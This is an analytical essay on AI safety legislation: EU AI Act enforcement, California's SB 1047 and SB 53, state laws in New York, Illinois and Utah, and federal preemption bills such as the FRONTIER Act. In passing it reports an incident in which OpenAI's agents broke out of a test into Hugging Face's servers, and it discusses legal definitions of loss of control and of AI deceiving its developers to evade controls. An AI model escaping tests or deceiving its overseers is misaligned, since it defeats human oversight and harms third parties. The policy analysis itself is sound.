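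The Commission is known only to have requested information from the two companies. Several newspapers wrote that it was investigating them, but on November 9 Virkkunen still described an investigation as a possible later step. By the beginning of December, the Commission had not announced a fine or an order to restrict a model.

Although four months is not long for a new regulator, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which urged the Commission to use its powers early, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years", as she told Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. In November, an open letter to EU leaders called for evaluations, fines and removal from the market if the requests weren't enough (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

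The AI Office has practical problems too. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and it has hired more people since. The EU also took months to test Anthropic's Mythos, following American export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. A European right to evaluate a model may therefore be of little use when the American government restricts access to the model.

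### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes a test

Four members of Parliament have warned that the Act does "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". They include Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act. The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties for advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. A Commission spokesman has also claimed that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

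Both sides can cite Article 2 of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks out of a closed test and into another company's servers fits neither description well. OpenAI had planned a laboratory test, but it led to a real attack on Hugging Face.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market. This suited the dispute of 2023, which was mainly about models that companies sold. The Commission's strongest remedy is to take a model off the European market, which looks weak in the cases it now faces because it does not stop the developer from running the model in a laboratory in California. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that a company can also say it has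 shut down the offending model and is using a different one.

If the Commission imposes a fine over one of these incidents, a court may have to decide the question. Until then, the Commission can keep asking for information without having to prove its position.

### The dispute that ended and the ones that moved

The three governments failed to get codes of conduct instead of binding law, and neither they nor their companies seem to be trying to reopen the question. When EU ministers met on December 1, 2026, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, wanted Europe to take a leading part in building an international framework for AI safety. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that Hungary had proposed compulsory independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories. The 2023 compromise appears to have settled whether frontier developers should have binding duties at all.

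The question of acceptable risk moved to a technical forum. The Act gave a role to the code's authors and to a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who advise the AI Office on which models pose systemic risks and can alert it to new dangers. The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control, models that are hard to monitor and AI systems that improve themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel can't set a risk limit that binds companies. Someone who thinks a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is intolerable and someone who would accept it can both support this arrangement, so it defers the question of acceptable risk.

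Industry had complained about the burden of the law, and in July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the law's main duties by two years, including those for general-purpose models. In September Virkkunen opposed a delay but insisted that technical standards had to be ready, as MLex reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. The standards were not ready, and in November the Commission itself proposed a delay in a package of amendments called the Omnibus.

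The Omnibus took effect in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2, 2028, a year longer than before. The Omnibus also bans, from December 2, 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

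The enforcement date for general-purpose models stayed at August 2, 2026, and the threshold stayed at 10^25, probably in part because developers of these models already had a finished code to follow, even though it was late. Companies with high-risk systems were still waiting for standards. Opponents of the high-risk rules gained a 16-month delay without having to persuade anyone that the rules were wrong.

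## How California, New York and Illinois negotiated their laws

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first bill to regulate frontier models, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a much lighter one, SB 53, a year later. New York and Illinois then enacted similar laws, but a similar bill failed in Utah.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to set up protection against hackers and a way to shut a model down promptly before they began to train it. They would also have had to write a safety plan beforehand, specific enough for an outsider to check whether they had followed it.

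The bill also banned releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Examples of critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A laboratory that used such a model to design its successor would therefore seem to have broken the law even if it never sold the model.

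Technology investors and business groups fought the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that it would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called its requirements premature. OpenAI (2024) argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because they affect national security and because separate state laws would slow innovation. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to state agencies overseeing weapons risks. But Wiener had little to negotiate over, because OpenAI's main objection was to state regulation itself, which amendments to the bill could not resolve.

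In a letter of July 2024, Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill if legislators adopted all the amendments it proposed. Under these amendments, large developers would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company had no plan, ignored its plan or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. In return, a company would share liability for a catastrophe if defects in its plan had contributed to it.

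Anthropic thought this should appeal to honest sceptics, who could skip precautions against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril". The offer was in effect a contingent agreement, since a developer who is sure no catastrophe will happen expects to pay nothing. But like any liability rule, it would be weak against the largest harms.

Legislators adopted many of the amendments. They removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and limited the state's power to act before harm occurred. They kept annual audits, a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and identity checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model. In a second letter on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as about halfway between the original bill and the version it had suggested. It now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it wasn't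 certain. OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill the same day.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mostly to the bill's coverage. The bill selected models by computing power and cost, although a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and it applied strict standards even to the basic functions of a large system. He feared this would give the public a false sense of security. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors".

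A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects developers by computing power, and exempts those with low revenue from the main duties. His criticism of SB 1047's coverage also applies to SB 53. The duties changed far more than the coverage between the two bills, so they were probably the bigger obstacle in 2024. Newsom could reply that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light.

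### What the expert report contributed

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a report on how California should govern AI. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report, took no position on any bill.

Newsom had written that a law must rest on "empirical evidence and science", which could have meant waiting until models hurt somebody. The report defined evidence to include simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies, so legislators could meet his condition before a disaster.

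The sponsors of SB 53 used the report as a checklist. The state's Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) quotes a letter in which the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, and its allies match four parts of the bill to the report's recommendations: published safety plans, published results of risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The report probably mattered most as common ground between Newsom and Wiener. It allowed Newsom to follow the advice of experts he had chosen without admitting that his veto had been a mistake, and it allowed Wiener to get a law passed.

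Legislators didn't take all of the report's advice. One of its principles lists three key instruments for transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. The findings at the start of SB 53 repeat that sentence almost word for word but leave out third-party evaluations.

In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), citing the report, proposed annual outside audits starting in 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow. The requirement appears in one published version of the bill but not in the next.

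Dropping the audit requirement did not win over the trade associations. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill in September. But Anthropic (2025) endorsed it three days after the last amendments. The Senate had passed an early version unanimously in May, before the Assembly added the duty to publish safety plans. Senators approved the amended bill by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, and the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) described its contents as "commonsense guardrails".

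### SB 1047 and SB 53, duty by duty

The July 2025 column includes the amendments that the Assembly committee proposed that month.

| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down promptly | The developer discloses whether it can | None |
| Before training | Security, shutdown capability and a safety plan | None tied to the start of training | None tied to the start of training |
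| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | The developer explains why it released a model that poses a catastrophic risk | The developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None, but the developer discloses how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
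| Largest fine on a developer | 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, then 30 percent | Amount left blank in the bill's July 8 text | $1 million per violation |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million to train | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in annual revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue |

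California's proposed limits on releasing risky models were weakened twice. Under SB 1047, a developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under the July draft of SB 53, it could release a model that posed a catastrophic risk if it published its reasons. The signed law dropped the requirement to publish reasons, but the developer must describe in its safety framework how it reviews risks before a release.

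SB 1047 also covered more companies. A firm that fine-tuned another company's covered model would have had the full duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to be able to shut down a customer's training run, among other duties. SB 53 applies only to developers. The well-funded start-up in the licensing example, with $30 million in revenue and a model trained using 2 × 10^26 operations, would have had all of SB 1047's duties if the training cost more than $100 million. Under SB 53 it has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but it doesn't need a safety framework.

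SB 1047 and SB 53 differ in the size of their fines and in what triggers them. For a model that cost $1 billion in compute to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. But SB 1047's large fines applied only if the violation harmed someone, caused property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that only failed to publish its plan would have faced a court order instead, whereas SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a fine for that failure. The amount of an SB 53 fine depends on how severe the violation is, and the maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

 

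SB 1047 also required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. To judge this, a court could compare a developer's safety plan with those of similar companies. In SB 53, "due care" appears only in the legislature's statement of intent. Victims of an AI disaster could still sue under ordinary law, but SB 53 gives them no new standard to rely on.

SB 53 therefore resembles Anthropic's 2024 proposal without the part that burdened developers most. Companies decide what goes into their plans, they have 15 days to report most incidents, and the state created no new regulator, but the law omits the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had offered in exchange. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that transparency alone might let companies declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers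 to follow their own frameworks, but a company with a weak framework can easily comply.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 anyway and asked for later improvements, such as requiring more detail about tests and letting regulators update the rules. It also wrote that prescriptive technical mandates had "plagued" the 2024 effort, a harsher judgment than it had made at the time.

The signed law goes further than SB 1047 in one respect, by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The July draft would have required them to publish these assessments, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential.

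### What outsiders can learn about compliance

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but so far the public can judge compliance mainly from what companies publish about themselves. Anyone can read a developer's safety framework and the report it publishes with each new model, but incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' complaints are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first annual summaries of incidents and complaints, which will be anonymous, are due from January 1, 2027.

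Only the attorney general can seek the fines. Before the bill passed, the state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without extra money, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. That estimate may be too high for the final law, which has the Office of Emergency Services collect incident reports.

The law's narrow definition of an incident may also keep the number of reports low. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Otherwise, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, and only if that deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased the risk of catastrophe.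 The July 2025 draft also counted a loss of control that damaged property. SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in more clearly, because its definition included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

### New York gives up its release ban

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while Congress was debating a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. The bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm was much the same as SB 1047's. Governor Hochul had not yet signed the bill when Newsom signed SB 53 in September, and by December she could cite SB 53 as a working compromise in the state where most of the leading companies are based.

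The agreed amendments brought New York's law close to California's. They removed the ban and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. An early requirement for outside evaluation was also dropped after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. As in California, developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. New York's law is weaker than California's in that it has no whistleblower protections.

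New York's legislators insisted on a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, as in SB 1047, rather than California's 15 days. A developer now has to report any incident that both laws cover to New York within 72 hours, so California's longer deadline makes little difference. When lives are in immediate danger, California's deadline is shorter, at 24 hours.

The two concessions were unequal. A report within 72 hours helps officials respond after an incident, while the ban could have kept a dangerous model off the market. The ban's practical value is uncertain, though, because a company confident enough to release a model would usually have judged the risk reasonable.

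### Illinois brings back outside audits

Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature approved in 2026, has the same core as the California and New York laws but makes outside audits compulsory, which CSIS calls a "hard obligation". Michigan's HB 4668 would also require audits but was not close to passing in June 2026. A Massachusetts bill follows California in requiring only disclosure.

SB 1047's auditors would have assessed compliance with all the developer's safety duties, including reasonable care. Anthropic worried that this wording was too vague and could distract auditors from the core of the bill. Under the 2025 draft of SB 53, auditors would only have checked whether a developer had substantially followed its own plan. This simpler check is easier to do consistently, and it would catch a company that ignored its promises, but not one that had promised very little.

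Illinois's requirement could matter beyond the state because a developer has one set of safety procedures for the whole country. An auditor who examines them for Illinois will also be examining the procedures that protect people in California. The law also gives auditing firms a reason to hire staff, a process that California's legislators had expected to take until 2030.

### Utah's "unfixable" bill

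Doug Fiefia's HB 286 in Utah followed the California model closely. It covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year, and gave them 15 days to report incidents. As in California, whistleblowers could sue. Fiefia also wanted large developers to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach.

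Child safety is popular with Republicans, and the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the Senate after the White House letter calling it "an unfixable bill", Broadband Breakfast reports.

Anthropic had told California's legislators which changes would win its support, and Hochul had bargained with New York's legislators over each clause. The White House called Fiefia's bill unfixable and made no counteroffer. It objected to his state regulating developers at all, so he could not have met the objection by lengthening a deadline or cutting a fine. OpenAI's objection to SB 1047 was similar, but Wiener could ignore it and pass his bill anyway. Fiefia's Republican legislature was less willing to defy a Republican president.

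Fiefia's voters don't seem to have minded. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. He can bring the bill back as a senator in 2027, unless Congress stops states from passing such laws.

### Did SB 53 raise the standard or hold it down?

Supporters of modest laws often argue that a first compromise makes the next step easier. By this argument, SB 53 showed that a state could regulate frontier developers without driving them away, and other states could then add requirements of their own. New York's shorter deadline and Illinois's audits fit this account. Requiring an audit is also a smaller step once developers have to publish a safety plan, because the auditor has something to check.

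But the timing casts doubt on this reading. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025, before SB 53 passed, that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills with annual audits. SB 53 may have helped Illinois pass its law, but it wasn't the source of the idea. Illinois also acted in the spring of 2026, around the time Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, which had alarmed even the White House.

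Critics can argue instead that SB 53 set a low standard that other states copied. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York adopted SB 53's definition of catastrophe and its revenue threshold, and Utah's bill used the same thresholds and deadline. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan requires a developer to be able to shut its model down. New York's legislature passed a release ban before SB 53 became law, but the ban was gone three months after SB 53's enactment.

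That is suggestive, but Newsom had vetoed a release ban in 2024, when there was no compromise to copy, so Hochul might have rejected New York's ban even if California had never passed SB 53. Legislators elsewhere learned from Newsom's veto and his later signing of SB 53 which rules the governor of a state full of AI companies would reject and which he would sign.

The evidence fits the first reading better for duties that produce information, such as audits and incident reports, which have become stricter since 2025. It fits the second better for duties that could stop a developer. No state has yet banned unsafe releases or required an off switch, and the companies' own accidents in the summer of 2026 happened after all three legislatures had voted.

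## How Washington traded federal rules against state laws

AI companies want Congress to replace state laws with one national rule, and people who want stricter oversight ask for federal safety duties in return. In most versions of this trade, developers accept duties such as outside audits, and Congress stops the states from adding more.

How much each side gains depends on whether the federal law sets a ceiling or a floor. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, New York could no longer enforce its 72-hour deadline under a ceiling. A floor would leave that deadline in place and displace only state deadlines longer than 15 days.

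### The 2025 pause on state laws

The AI "pause" that senators debated in the summer of 2025 would have paused state regulation while companies kept developing AI as before. The House had passed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI rules as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed taking funding away from states that enforced such rules, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025).

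Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became one of the moratorium's leading critics in the Senate. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* describes the compromise she and Cruz announced on June 30. They cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights of publicity (people's control over the commercial use of their name, face or voice). But a state law would lose its exemption if it imposed an "undue or disproportionate burden".

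The deal lasted about a day. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's own amendment to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

Critics feared that companies would use the burden clause to undo the exemptions, while R Street, which supported the moratorium, expected states to stretch them to regulate AI under another name. R Street also thought that the exemptions were mostly redundant, because the moratorium already didn't cover laws that apply to everyone, such as consumer protection law. If that was right, Blackburn's main gain was a shorter pause.

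A state law that makes chatbot companies check their users' ages seems exempt because it protects children online, but a company could argue that the checks burden chatbots more than other websites. A judge would then have to decide whether the burden was disproportionate.

Vague wording can help negotiators when each side expects to win in court, because both then think they got the better deal, but it hurts when each side fears the other's reading. Suppose an exemption that holds up in court gains a state 10 points and loses developers 10. If the state thinks the exemption has a 30 percent chance of holding up, it expects to gain 3 points. If developers put the chance at 80 percent, they expect to lose 8. With a clear exemption, developers would have lost only 2 more points and the state would have gained 7 more.

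The deal may have failed for reasons other than its wording. State legislators, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, and a better list of exemptions would not have satisfied all of them. The opposition was also smaller than the 99 votes suggest. Only one senator voted to keep the moratorium, so most of its supporters must have given up on it by then.

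Blackburn's later proposals suggest that she objected less to preemption than to getting so little for it. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that by March 2026 she was promoting a bill that combined preemption with protections for children, artists and conservative speech. An outline from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn proposes displacing state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. In exchange, large developers would have to write plans for managing that risk, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security.

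### What the White House could do without Congress

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when House majority leader Steve Scalise said they would try to add a ban on state AI rules to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen responded that Congress should write national protections as "a regulatory floor". This attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

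Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 on December 11. It set up the Justice Department task force that challenges state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. As Butler pointed out, a president can direct federal officials but cannot repeal a state law.

The pressure may have worked in Colorado without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Butler's organisation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado may have had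 its own reasons for the change, but defending a law in court costs a state money even if the law would have survived.

In its legislative framework of March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", wording close to the phrase that had caused trouble the previous summer. States would keep their zoning laws, rules on their own use of AI, and general laws protecting children and consumers. The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI. The protections it offered in return mostly concerned children, energy costs, scams, and digital copies of people's faces and voices, so the framework offered little to people worried about a catastrophe.

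The White House postponed its order on voluntary reviews of frontier models in May, and Trump signed it in early June. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's 2024 act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

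| Action | What it does | Who has to obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Tells officials to challenge state laws and withhold some broadband money | Federal agencies |
| Legislative framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress for a national standard | Nobody |
| Order on frontier models, June 2026 | Sets up voluntary reviews of new models | Federal agencies, while companies may decline |
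| FTC's proposed statement, July 2026 | Argues that federal law overrides some state AI laws | Nobody, while it is a proposal |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Records promises by six companies | Nobody, in law |

None of these actions displaces a state law or requires a developer to do anything. The accord could still affect the trade in Congress. A company that has already promised to hire an outside auditor has less reason to fight a law requiring one, but it can argue that the promise makes the law unnecessary.

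### The Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, was the first detailed bipartisan version of the trade in the House. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire a licensed auditor every six months. In return, it would have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models. The federal requirements and the limit on states would both have expired after three years.

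States would have kept control over how people use AI, but it's hard to separate use from development. California's SB 942, for example, requires watermarks on AI-generated content. People come across the watermark when they use the product, yet Trahan's office said the draft would preempt part of that law. The office also said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the language could preempt all three.

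Two technology trade associations supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, objected to its preemption of state laws (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, who later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that the draft traded away state laws "for nothing in return". That criticism was unfair, because the draft would have required outside audits nationwide, and Illinois was the only state that had required them.

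### The FRONTIER Act

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. It covers any developer that has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Every covered developer would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model it deploys. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain a licensed evaluator that can inspect its records at any time. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that this top tier contains about five companies.

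The hypothetical start-up with $30 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had no duties as a large developer under the June draft. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have the reporting duties but still wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit.

The bill also requires evaluators to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is more than most frontier laws offer, but two evaluators could still reach opposite verdicts on the same model if only one of them would tolerate a large risk for new medicines.

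Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The commerce secretary could stop a model for up to 45 days with a first order and for 90 days with a final order, which the secretary could renew only after finding again that the danger was imminent. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day. In return, developers would get some protection, because no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This might have prevented the export controls that took two Anthropic models offline in June, depending on how a judge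 read the government's reasons.

Section 9(b) would preempt state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on the protection of minors, the use of AI, and government purchasing. The preemption is much narrower than in the June draft, but section 9 has no expiry date, so states would not automatically regain these powers after three years.

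The word "new" in the clause could mean obligations that states adopt after the bill passes, in which case the California, New York and Illinois laws would survive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the clause is aimed at exactly those laws, but a judge would start with the text of the act. The three areas also include any state requirement to get outside approval before a release, which rules out a state licence. They don't appear to include a plain ban on unsafe releases under which each developer judges its own model. Congress could therefore displace the reporting rules New York kept while leaving the state free to revive the ban it gave up, unless a court found some other conflict with federal law.

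There could also be a gap between the two sets of rules, though the sponsors could fix this in one sentence. Large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, while section 9 has no delayed start. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement published by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready.

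### What each group says about preemption

Industry argues mainly from cost. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the trade group CCIA. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers far more than frontier safety, on which only three states have passed laws, all similar. Matt Schruers of CCIA has a better case in areas such as online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages and others restrict the personal information they could use to do it. The FRONTIER Act would not resolve most of these conflicts.

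State legislators answer that they can act while Congress can't, and that Congress can learn what works from their experiments. In a June 16 letter, 203 of them from 42 states, almost evenly divided between the parties, asked Congress to remove preemption from the Great American AI Act, warning that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". But a frontier model is dangerous in every state at once, and Keith reports that Utah's Doug Fiefia, who signed the letter, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The FRONTIER Act divides responsibility in a similar way. That division is awkward for Fiefia because he plans to reintroduce his bill on safety plans and incident reports, two subjects that section 9(b) would take from the states.

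Safety groups worry that a federal law would be weak and stay weak. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft turned the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling, and called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control, but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The sponsors can reply that a national audit protects people in the 47 states without a frontier law. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, backed the bill after the sponsors narrowed the preemption in July, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Carson's concern about a ceiling still applies to the three subjects the bill covers, particularly if officials can only raise the thresholds.

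Butler of EPIC, the main civil liberties group in this debate, argues that a federal law matching the strongest state protections would produce a common standard without a preemption clause, because courts already set aside state laws that directly conflict with federal ones. Industry can fairly object that most differences between state laws aren't direct conflicts. A company that must file five different incident forms can obey all five laws, so no court would excuse it from any of them. And if Congress adopted the strictest state rules without preemption, developers would get nothing in exchange for their support.

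### The election and Trahan's floor

The terms changed considerably between 2025 and the end of 2026.

| Proposal | State rules it would displace | For how long | Federal safety duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Most rules aimed specifically at AI | 10 years | None |
| Blackburn–Cruz, June 2025 | The same, with more explicit exemptions | 5 years | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Rules on how companies develop models | 3 years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits every six months |
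| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | No expiry date | Three tiers of duties, and emergency orders |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | No full text yet | Wider incident reporting, and audits of automated AI research |

Republicans controlled the House in June, so Trahan, a Democrat, needed a Republican partner to have any chance of a vote. Obernolte was a strong partner because he chairs the House Republican Policy Committee, and preemption was his party's top priority. But her fellow Democrats could instead wait for the November election. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted on June 17 that if Democrats won the House, the party's own framework would probably replace her deal with Obernolte. Like the optimistic players in Yildiz's model,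 Democrats who expected to win had good reason to turn down the June draft. They had to wait only five months to negotiate from a better position, and the state laws would stay in force in the meantime.

The expected majority does not explain every change. In her home state of Massachusetts, Trahan also faced an advertising campaign against preemption and criticism from state legislators. She and Obernolte narrowed the clause in July, when he still had the stronger position in the House.

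The largest concession came after the election. On November 19, sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published an outline in which the federal rules would be only a floor. Deciding which state laws are more protective could be difficult. For example, a state might require reports within 72 hours but count a loss of control only if it injures someone, while the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control. If a court compared the laws clause by clause, a developer might have to combine the state's deadline with the federal definition. If it compared them as a whole, one would override the other, and it isn't obvious which.

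A floor also removes most of what developers wanted in return for accepting federal rules. A company that meets the federal standard usually meets any weaker state rule already, so displacing that rule saves it little beyond paperwork. The stricter laws, which industry wanted to escape, would stay. Developers might still value the limits on emergency orders, or hope that a strong federal law would persuade states to stop adding their own. Waiting is also riskier for them than it was in June, because Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues.

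Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By early December he had not accepted Trahan's changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. His support matters less in a House with a Democratic majority, but it may matter more once a bill leaves the House, because Democrats will still need four Republican senators to pass most bills and more to override a veto.

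## How earlier partial bans and negotiated rules turned out

The AI compromises in Washington, Brussels and the states are too recent to know how they will turn out. Four older cases from other fields have a longer record: the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, the British limit on embryo research, an American pause in funding for certain virus experiments, and a few dozen US regulations that officials negotiated with the people affected.

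### The test ban that left out underground tests

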